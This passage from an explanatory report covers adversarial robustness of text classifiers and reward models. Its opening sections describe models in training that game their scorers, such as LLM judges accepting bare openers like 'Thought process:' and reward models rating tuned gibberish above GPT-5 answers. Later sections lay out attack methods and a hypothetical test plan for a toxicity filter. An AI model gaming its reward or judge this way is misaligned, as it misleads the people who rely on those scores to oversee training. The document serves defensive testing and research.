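where R_i is its score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets a strong push, whether it scored 5 for being good or for containing a phrase that the reward model overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect of training a model to score well on a reward model, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As the ordinary reward model's score kept rising, the gold score rose and then fell. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the early rise in the gold score follows the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point.

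Training can also produce text that fools a scoring model without anyone intending it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a model to answer reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5 72B judging whether each answer matched a reference solution. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9%, OpenAI's o1 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. The researchers then trained a judge with 20,000 extra examples of empty openers labelled as wrong. It rejected nearly all the openers and symbols they tried, including ones it had not seen in training.

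*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that after about 450 training steps, scores from a small judge model kept rising while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. This happened because the model being trained had learned to produce answers such as a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which could pass the judge. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its actions with code-like strings that caused the judge to make errors, until the addition of a style check stopped this behavior.

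A better scorer can delay reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak scorer, which agreed with a panel of stronger scorers on 76% to 82% of judgements, with a strong scorer, which agreed on 92%. The model trained with the weak scorer peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the strong scorer was still improving at the end of training.

Gradient-guided tests do not cover all of this risk. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such failures, includes a reward model that had resisted gradient attacks, yet a model in training still learned to exploit it. A gradient attack edits a given text token by token, while a model in training can change its whole way of answering.

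Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed the usual restraints on an attack to stress-test the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Their attacking model wrote ordinary answers, but a fixed scrambling of its tokens turned them into nonsense before the reward model read them. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the attacking model to raise the score. The reward model gave reference answers by GPT-5 an average of 17.5 points and the trained gibberish 43.8, and all 800 gibberish answers scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5, so the high scores came from the training and not from nonsense as such. Such gibberish is much harder to reach in real training, which starts from readable text and usually penalises large changes.

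A milder effect reached ChatGPT, which developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward signal that favoured creature words, used in training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit then spread to other modes.

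### Training a chatbot on a hardened reward model

If a model in training is an attacker, a reward model hardened against attacks should produce a better chatbot. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on either an ordinary reward model or one hardened with their combined method. RLHF usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ r(x, y) \big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) ,$$

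where π is the chatbot in training and π₀ is its starting version. The KL term measures how far the chatbot's word probabilities have drifted from where they began, and β sets the price of drifting. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then compared the chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts.

| Hardening | β | Preferred hardened | Preferred ordinary | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% | 11.0% |
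| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% | 15.3% |
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% | 11.1% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% | 14.0% |

The chatbots trained on hardened reward models also drifted less. All four differences in preference are statistically significant and in the same direction, but small. In the first row, the lead is about 71 prompts out of 1,774, and the average difference is 0.07 on a scale from −2 to 2. Most of the benefit came from RLHF itself. With β at 0.01, the chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model beat the untrained one by 55.5% to 39.2%, and hardening at high strength widened that to 57.7% against 37.3%.

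The significance test accounts for chance differences between prompts but not between training runs, and a second run with the same settings might differ by a few points. The judge was itself a language model and had its own weaknesses. Robustness may not explain the whole gain, because the medium-strength reward model was slightly more accurate on ordinary preference tests than the unhardened one (67.8% against 66.9%). The high-strength model's accuracy differed from the unhardened model's by only 0.2 points, so accuracy is a less likely explanation for its gain.

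The smaller drift may mean that the hardened reward models were harder to exploit, but a chatbot that learned less would also drift less. The ordinary reward model never caused a collapse like the one Zhao and colleagues saw, so there may have been little exploitation to prevent. Longer training with a smaller β would give the chatbot more opportunity to exploit both kinds of reward model, so hardening could make a larger difference.

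## The argument for testing robustness before deployment

A developer can wait for attackers to expose a classifier's weaknesses and then repair them, or look for the weaknesses before release. Biggio and Roli recommend looking first, by modelling a likely attacker and simulating the attack. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The classifier will meet people who gain from its errors.
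2. Its accuracy on ordinary text does not reveal the errors those people can cause.
3. The developer can find many of these errors beforehand at modest cost.
4. Some of the harm is impossible to undo after release.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

The best evidence that classifiers face motivated opponents is historical. Spammers have been rewording messages to get past filters for more than twenty years, and Apruzzese and colleagues found old tricks still in use on phishing pages. Laboratory attacks add little to this evidence, because the researchers themselves played the attackers. Some classifiers have no opponents, such as one that sorts a library's catalogue by subject, where nobody profits from a misfiled book. A program that ranks job applications is different, because every applicant gains from a higher rank.

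White-box attacks give the most direct evidence that ordinary accuracy tests miss errors. GBDA, for example, changed BERT's prediction on nearly every news item BERT had classified correctly. When people check the edited texts, such success rates fall, sometimes by half, because many edits change the correct label, but plenty of real errors remain. The injury filter built by Ziegler and colleagues gives clearer evidence because people checked every failure. It missed almost no injuries in ordinary testing, yet one person with a suitable tool could typically find a new failure in under half an hour. The comparisons across model sizes show that developers also can't assume a larger model is robust.

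Testing a classifier of BERT's size takes little time and money. At the speeds reported in the papers that introduced the attacks, TextGrad would take about an hour to attack 1,000 short reviews, and GBDA five or six hours. Rewriting 1,000 texts with GPT-4o, at seven cents each, would cost $70. Large language models cost more to attack, and human labels can cost more than the computing. The word "many" in the premise is needed because a search never finds every error, and certificates cover only the edits specified in them.

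The premise that the harm lasts has the least experimental support, and whether it holds depends on the system. The operator of an online spam filter can replace it overnight, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Fixing a classifier also does not undo the harm to someone who has already read a threat it missed. Flaws in a reward model can also pass into the chatbots trained with it, and replacing the reward model afterwards does not remove them.

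### Test, disclose or withhold

These premises can lead to three different conclusions, and people who accept one may reasonably reject another.

The most modest conclusion is that developers should test robustness before deployment. This requires only that the classifier has adversaries and hidden errors, and that searching for those errors is practical. Even if every error were easy to repair later, a test that takes little compute would still be worth running.

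A duty to disclose the results also requires someone who can act on them. A newspaper choosing a comment filter could use the attack's success rate to decide how many human moderators to keep. The developer would have to report that rate with the attack used, the edit budget, the number of texts and the share of edits that readers accepted. The rate would mean little without the budget, because the same attack succeeds far more often when it may change more words. Publishing the successful texts would help attackers, so a developer might reasonably keep those private.

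Withholding a system until it meets a robustness threshold is much harder to justify than testing it, because going without the system may be worse than deploying it. A forum might receive 10,000 abusive comments a day, 500 of them disguised. Its current filter catches 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones. A new filter that caught 97% of the plain ones and 5% of the disguised ones would catch 640 more abusive comments a day overall, despite being worse at catching disguised ones.

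| | Plain comments missed | Disguised comments missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present filter | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |
| New filter | 285 | 475 | 760 |

The new filter is less robust, but it misses only slightly more than half as many comments as the old one. If every miss does equal harm, the forum should keep the old filter only if more than about 58% of abuse is disguised. A rule against deploying any filter less robust than its predecessor would therefore do harm here. The case for withholding a system is strongest when a single failure would be very serious, when repair is impossible, or when people can manage without the system for a while.

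### Why an average can mislead

A low average success rate can still give an attacker good odds. If each attacked text has an independent probability p of getting through, the probability that at least one of n gets through is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

With p = 2% and n = 100, the chance that at least one text evades the classifier is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker needs only 35 texts for a better than even chance. Whether this matters depends on the harm. A spammer who wants thousands of messages to arrive gains little from one, but one may be enough for a person sending a threat.

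Attacks are rarely independent. In an extreme case, one attacker in fifty knows a trick that always works, and everyone else always fails. The average success rate is still 2%, but a given attacker now has only a 2% chance of getting anything through, and the one who knows the trick gets all 100 texts through. Tricks also spread, so many more attackers may soon know this one.

An average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose attacks succeed on 51% of abusive comments that use a certain kind of slur, which make up 2% of the test set, and on 1% of the rest. The overall rate is again 2%, but an attacker who discovers the weak spot has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. Developers should therefore report results by category as well as overall.

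### What a clean test proves

Now suppose an attack fails on all 1,000 texts in a random sample. The true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which 1,000 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.30\% .$$

If no attack succeeds in testing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker with 100 texts would still have a 26% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. To reduce that chance to 1%, the success rate would have to be about 0.01%, and showing this would take roughly 30,000 trials without a success.

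The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the texts that attackers will start from. A thousand edits of the same ten messages would not qualify. More importantly, the bound applies only to the attack that the developer ran, at the search length they used. A longer search may succeed far more often, as it did in Tamber and colleagues' tests on retrievers, and testing more texts with the shorter search would not reveal this.

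### The attacker in the test may not exist

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most work on defences studies abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. Real attackers seldom have to start from a given input and change it slightly. A spammer, for example, can write a message from scratch. An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until the system makes a mistake, which the paper calls a test set attack. If a filter misses 2% of ordinary spam, someone who sends 100 varied messages has the same 87% chance as before of getting at least one through, without any adversarial edits. Evidence that real attackers seldom compute gradients also supports the paper's argument.

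A developer should accept most of this objection and base the test's permitted edits on a description of the attacker, not on habit. Testing small edits is still informative, because an attacker who can write anything can also make small edits. If these edits succeed and keep the message usable, a less restricted attacker can do at least as well, but if they fail, the developer has learned little about that attacker. The objection is stronger against expensive defences, because blocking small edits may achieve nothing if attackers can rewrite the message.

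### Ordinary language may cause more errors

Slang, dialect and new topics affect far more texts than attackers do. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the definition of robustness borrowed from images covers too little of the variation in language. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial changes from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of text a model receives.

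The objection that ordinary changes in language cause more errors than attacks will often be right. If attackers edit 1% of texts and fool the classifier on half of those, they add at most half a percentage point to its error rate. A change in slang that lowers accuracy from 93% to 90% adds three points. A developer who can run only one test should probably use recent, varied text from real users.

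Errors caused by attackers are likely to do more harm than errors caused by shifts in language, because attackers concentrate on the scams and threats that the filter exists to stop, whereas shifts in language cause errors regardless of what gets through. Testing on recent, ordinary text and testing against attacks therefore cannot replace each other. The two problems overlap somewhat, since Wu and colleagues found that fixed paraphrases and typos caused errors in reward models with no attacker present.

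### Robustness can cost accuracy

NIST's 2025 taxonomy warns that a system optimised for robustness may be less accurate, so an organisation may have to choose between the two. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a mathematical example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their artificial data contain one solid clue, which agrees with the correct label with probability p and which the attacker can't change. There are also many faint clues, which together identify the label almost perfectly but which the attacker can reverse. They proved that any classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on unaltered data has, under attack, an accuracy of at most

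$$\frac{p}{1-p} \, \delta .$$

Suppose the one feature that an attack cannot change predicts the correct label with probability p = 95%. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data is then at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only that feature is 95% accurate in both cases. Giving up four points of ordinary accuracy therefore raises accuracy under attack by at least 76 points, but a developer who expects few attacks might prefer to keep the four points.

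The example proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but not that they do in every text classifier. Training on TextGrad's edits made BERT much less accurate on unedited reviews, but training on HotFlip's misspellings did not. Testing a classifier does not reduce its accuracy. The objection applies to a fixed robustness threshold, which could push a developer to give up too much ordinary accuracy. A sensible release rule therefore also sets a minimum for ordinary accuracy.

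### Monitoring and repair may work better

Testing before release relies on the developer's guesses about attackers, whereas monitoring shows what they actually do. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) formally defends reacting to attacks. In its model, a defender who reacts can do nearly as well as one who follows the best fixed plan made in advance, provided the reacting defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one. This defender also needs to know less about what attackers want. Biggio and Roli recommend simulating attacks but accept that reacting is sometimes more effective.

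This argument is strong for spam, because messages arrive in large numbers, users report the ones that get through, and no single miss does much damage. But the guarantee compares losses over a long series of attacks, so it does not rule out an intolerable loss from the first one. It also requires the defender to notice attacks. A phishing page that a detector classifies as legitimate with high confidence may never reach an analyst, and a developer who has published a model's weights may never see how others use them.

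Testing also makes monitoring more useful. If a developer learns before release that misspelled threats get past the classifier, moderators can sample comments with unusual spelling from the first day.

### A threshold may reward passing known attacks

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that developers cannot measure a model's robustness to the worst possible attack, so they measure a substitute, and the model can improve on that substitute without becoming safer. Several of the training methods that Hou and colleagues and Raina and colleagues tested had this problem, holding up against one attack but not against a different or adapted one.

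A developer can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by keeping some attacks from the team that trains the model, changing them between releases, and asking someone to design an attack against the particular defence. Even then, passing the tests proves much less than failing them, which shows that a weakness exists. It is therefore easier to justify using a threshold to delay a system that fails than to certify that a system that passes is safe.

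### What European law requires

The AI Act, the main European law on AI, has a rule on adversarial examples that covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assesses credit. The listed uses include a text classifier that sorts CVs, but not an ordinary spam or toxicity filter.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page says high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults that arise in use, and paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs. The technical measures must address, "where appropriate", inputs designed to make the model err, and the text names adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical threshold, but it asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement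 methods.

Two other articles of the Act come closer to the three conclusions above. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act leaves providers to set these thresholds themselves. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity established by testing.

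The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as sorting CVs, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

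The same regulation created a duty that already matters to some text filters. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, the ban can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, which can include prompt filters. These safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them, but the text again gives no numerical standard. Misspelling a banned request is an obvious way round a prompt filter, so a provider would have good reason to test for it.

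Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing is a broader search for dangerous behaviour than testing classifiers with the edits described here, and it also has no numerical pass mark.

### Standards and guidance

If a provider's system meets a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding rule. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects on which it has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the only one of these standards published so far concerns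 quality management.

The draft standard most relevant to adversarial examples is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, which covers cybersecurity. It includes clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests, stating what the attacker knows, and setting acceptance criteria. As a draft, it is not binding. Its introduction suggests that developers shouldn't expect one pass mark for every system, because the aim is a level of security suited to each system's purpose and context, and providers may use alternative measures if they can justify them.

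The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition fits text badly. It doesn't require that a human would still give the original answer, so testers need their own check that the edit hasn't changed the correct label. It also excludes real attacks that make large changes, such as a spammer padding a message with 150 innocent words.

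Other standards are further along. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to test security before release and operators to test again before deployment, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne, which sells such testing, doesn't mention a required success rate. An earlier ETSI report on methods lists gradient-based attacks among the techniques for testers with full knowledge of a model. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg, includes ISO/IEC 24029, a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks.

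In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines common terms for attacks and defences and is meant to inform later standards. It is voluntary and sets no numerical threshold, so developers in both the United States and Europe have to choose their own.

### A test plan for a toxicity filter

In a hypothetical example, a forum plans to run a new toxicity filter, a fine-tuned BERT model, on its own servers. The filter blocks a comment or lets it through and shows no confidence score. All the numbers in this example are invented.

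The likely attacker wants to insult someone who will understand the insult. They don't mind if the comment looks odd, so edits must be valid but don't have to read naturally. The forum suspends accounts after ten blocked comments, which limits most people to ten attempts. A more skilled attacker could download BERT, train a substitute classifier on public data and search for edits that fool it, with no limit on attempts. The developer also runs white-box attacks to look for weaknesses that outsiders might find later and to decide whether publishing the weights would be safe.

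The developer tests the filter on 1,000 recent abusive comments that it blocks and was not trained on. A separate set of 300 threats lets the developer apply a stricter rule to the most serious category. The developer also uses a set of harmless comments to measure how often the filter blocks them by mistake.

Testing needs several kinds of attack because resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to another. Gradient-guided character edits follow HotFlip, but compute the exact effect of each shortlisted edit. Gradient-guided word swaps follow TextGrad. A greedy search over the same words uses no gradients, so if it does much better, the gradients may be misleading. The two attacks available to outsiders are transferring edits from the substitute model and rewriting the text with a language model.

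The developer repeats the character and word attacks at several budgets, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. At each budget, they lengthen the search until making it four times longer raises the success rate by less than two percentage points. They run every edited comment through the complete filter as ordinary text, so the success rate doesn't include edits that would fail in use because of tokenization.

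**The adapted attack.** This filter corrects spelling before classifying a comment, and a detector flags words that look like replacements. An attacker who knows this would look for an edited comment x′ that maximises

$$J\big(N(x'), y\big) - \lambda \, S(x') ,$$

where N is the spelling corrector, y is the label "toxic", S is the detector's suspicion score and λ controls how much the attacker avoids suspicion. Gradients can't pass through the corrector, so the attack uses the gradient at the corrected text to make a shortlist, then runs each candidate through the whole system. The developer also rescales the classifier's confidences before attacking, and runs the same attack with the corrector and detector switched off. If it fails even then, the attack is probably too weak to test the defence.

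Five people label each successful edit without seeing the original comment. They also label unedited comments, mixed in with the edits, to show how often they disagree even when nothing has been changed. An edit counts only if at least four of the five still call it toxic. If an edit fails this check, the attack may search for another edit of the same comment.

The table gives the results at the largest budget.

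| Attack | Access | Budget | Comments that got through | Still toxic to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided character edits | White-box | 20% of characters | 610 | 580 |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | White-box | 20% of words | 520 | 230 |
| Greedy word swaps | Confidence scores | 20% of words | 480 | 220 |
| Edits transferred from a substitute | Labels, ten attempts | 20% of characters or words | 90 | 80 |
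| Rewriting by a language model | Labels, ten attempts | No limit | 150 | 60 |

Labelling these 1,850 successes takes 9,250 ratings, which cost $555 at the six cents per rating that Morris and colleagues paid, or $5,550 at ten times that rate. The developer then counts a comment as broken if any attack in a group produced a valid edit. The two outsider attacks together broke 120 of the 1,000 comments, and all five attacks together broke 690.

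The forum wrote its release rule before seeing any results. It expects about 500 disguised insults a day, and its moderators can handle 75 that get through, so outsiders may succeed at most 15% of the time. The limit for threats is 1%. Each limit applies to the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate, not to the measured rate. The new filter must block no more harmless comments than the present one. The forum will publish the weights only if the rate for all attacks together is below 15%.

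For ordinary abuse, the filter passes, with a measured outsider rate of 12% and an upper limit of about 14%. The white-box results rule out publishing the weights. In the separate set of threats, outsiders got six of the 300 through, a rate of 2% with an upper limit of about 4%. The filter therefore fails the 1% limit for threats, which it would only just have met if none had got through. If the filter passes the check on harmless comments, the forum can launch it for ordinary abuse while moderators continue to review possible threats. After repairing the weakness, the developer should test with 300 new threats, because the old ones have influenced the design. The developer should also test again after any retraining, change of base model or new trick reported by moderators.
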